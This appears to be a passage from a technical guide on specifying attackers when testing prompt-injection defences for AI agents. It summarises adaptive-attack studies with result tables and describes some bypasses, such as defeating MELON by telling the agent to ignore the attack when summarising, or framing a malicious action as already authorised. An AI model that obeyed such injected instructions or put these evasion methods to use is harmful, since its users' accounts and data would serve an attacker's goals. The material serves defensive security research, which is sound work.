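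Testers should also separate attempts to develop an attack from attempts to use it. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, the attacker learns on one set of cases and then gets one try at each case in another set. Removing the component that reviewed the attacker's hypotheses lowered success only from 74.0% to 72.5% during learning, but by 17.8 percentage points on the new cases.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

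*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the study in which people outperformed the search. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, often using a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker tries something, scores the result and uses the score to write the next version. They generated attacks with gradients, reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 people. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power.

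Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Marking outside text as data and repeating the user's request had each held the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to as little as 1%, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard did better than the other filters, but attacks on it still succeeded 71% of the time.

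MELON, one of the twelve defences, shows why a specification should state the attacker's prior knowledge. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats the call as the result of an injection. When the attack search had no information about this mechanism, it succeeded 76% of the time. When it had full information about the defence, it added an instruction to ignore the attack when summarising, and succeeded 95% of the time.

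These rates estimate what a well-resourced attacker can do rather than what an ordinary stranger would achieve. When attacking the filters, for example, the search received their confidence scores, which someone sending an email wouldn't see. All twelve defences try either to make the model resist malicious text or to detect that text. Ma and colleagues point out that none of them restricts the agent's actions with outside rules, so the results provide little evidence about Progent, CaMeL or FIDES.

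### Adaptive tests of Progent and similar defences

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent in June 2026 with AgentDojo tasks and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Progent has a weak point that an adaptive attacker can target, because a language model writes its rules and may loosen them after reading a tool's output. The adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised. These are the average success rates over three runs:

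| Task group | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped, but the last column is weak evidence that it withstands an attacker who adapts. Narisetty and colleagues used a single handwritten template, and they suggest that its milder wording may have made the agent less likely to obey. An attacker could also choose the better attack for each group, which would give a mean of 4.8%. The office tasks lower every mean without testing the defence, because no attack worked on them even without Progent. Narisetty and colleagues work at LaunchSafe, a security company that builds tools on this kind of defence, but they state most of these limits themselves. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed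 under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

*AutoDojo* is a stronger test because a language model rewrites each injection over six rounds, seeing only how often earlier versions worked. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with five models. The results for GPT-4o mini include:

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
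| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

DRIFT compares tool calls with a plan and uses a model to remove planted instructions. ROPE blocks sensitive arguments whose values come from untrusted text. The adaptive attack sometimes succeeds less often than the fixed one because the adaptive attacker had to write new text and couldn't reuse a known attack. A real attacker could use whichever worked better.

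The defences that restrict actions held up much better than the filter. Progent's rate rose under adaptive attack with three of the other four models, but never above 4.6%. These rates may be too low, because Ma and colleagues developed the attacks against versions of Progent and DRIFT that used a different helper model than the final test did. Some of these researchers also helped create DRIFT and ROPE. On a second benchmark, AgentDyn, agents protected by Progent completed less than 7% of their ordinary tasks, so the low attack rates there have little practical value.

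In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues obtained a very different result for Progent without adapting their attacks to it. Across five models, attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time with Progent and 17.0% without any defence. Much of the difference comes from the attacker's goal, which is to change a value in a step that the task already requires, such as the amount of a refund. Progent usually allows that step because the agent needs the tool, and it often can't check the value because the correct one isn't available until the agent reads it. CaMeL held these attacks to 1.3%, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of the tasks when there was no attack, compared with 95.3% for undefended agents.

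### Which fields change the verdict

Testers can reuse most of their work on the eight fields from one attacker to the next, because the components, trusted parts and permitted influences mainly describe the system. Once a tester has written these down, each new attacker needs only a few lines.

Some fields need more care than others. The results above show that changing the goal, the number of attempts or the defence's settings can turn a pass into a failure. Changing the write set can too. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. When the attacker's goal is a leak, the read set matters just as much.

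Other details rarely change the verdict. Knowing how MELON works raised the attack's success rate from 76% to 95%, but the defence had failed either way. Prior knowledge needs more care when a defence depends on a secret and has not yet been broken. The exact time of observation seldom matters if the attacker only wants an appointment cancelled. A limit of 20 characters might matter, but the difference between 2,000 and 3,000 is unlikely to, since most malicious instructions fit in a few sentences.

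The permitted influences field is the hardest to shorten. Two annotators who checked Zhang and colleagues' draft cases agreed 84.7% of the time on whether the request settled the disputed decision, compared with 92.8% and 98.2% for the other two conditions. The field also matters most when the owner delegates many decisions. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks on GPT-4o mini, protected by PIGuard, succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% when the request left the choice of action to outside content.

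For the stranger, a short specification could read:

> The stranger can add messages to the inbox but can't change or delete existing ones, and can read only mail sent to their own address. They know how the assistant works and have 20 attempts to learn the account number. The monitor is on and allows mail only to addresses in the address book. Incoming mail may set appointment times but not recipients.
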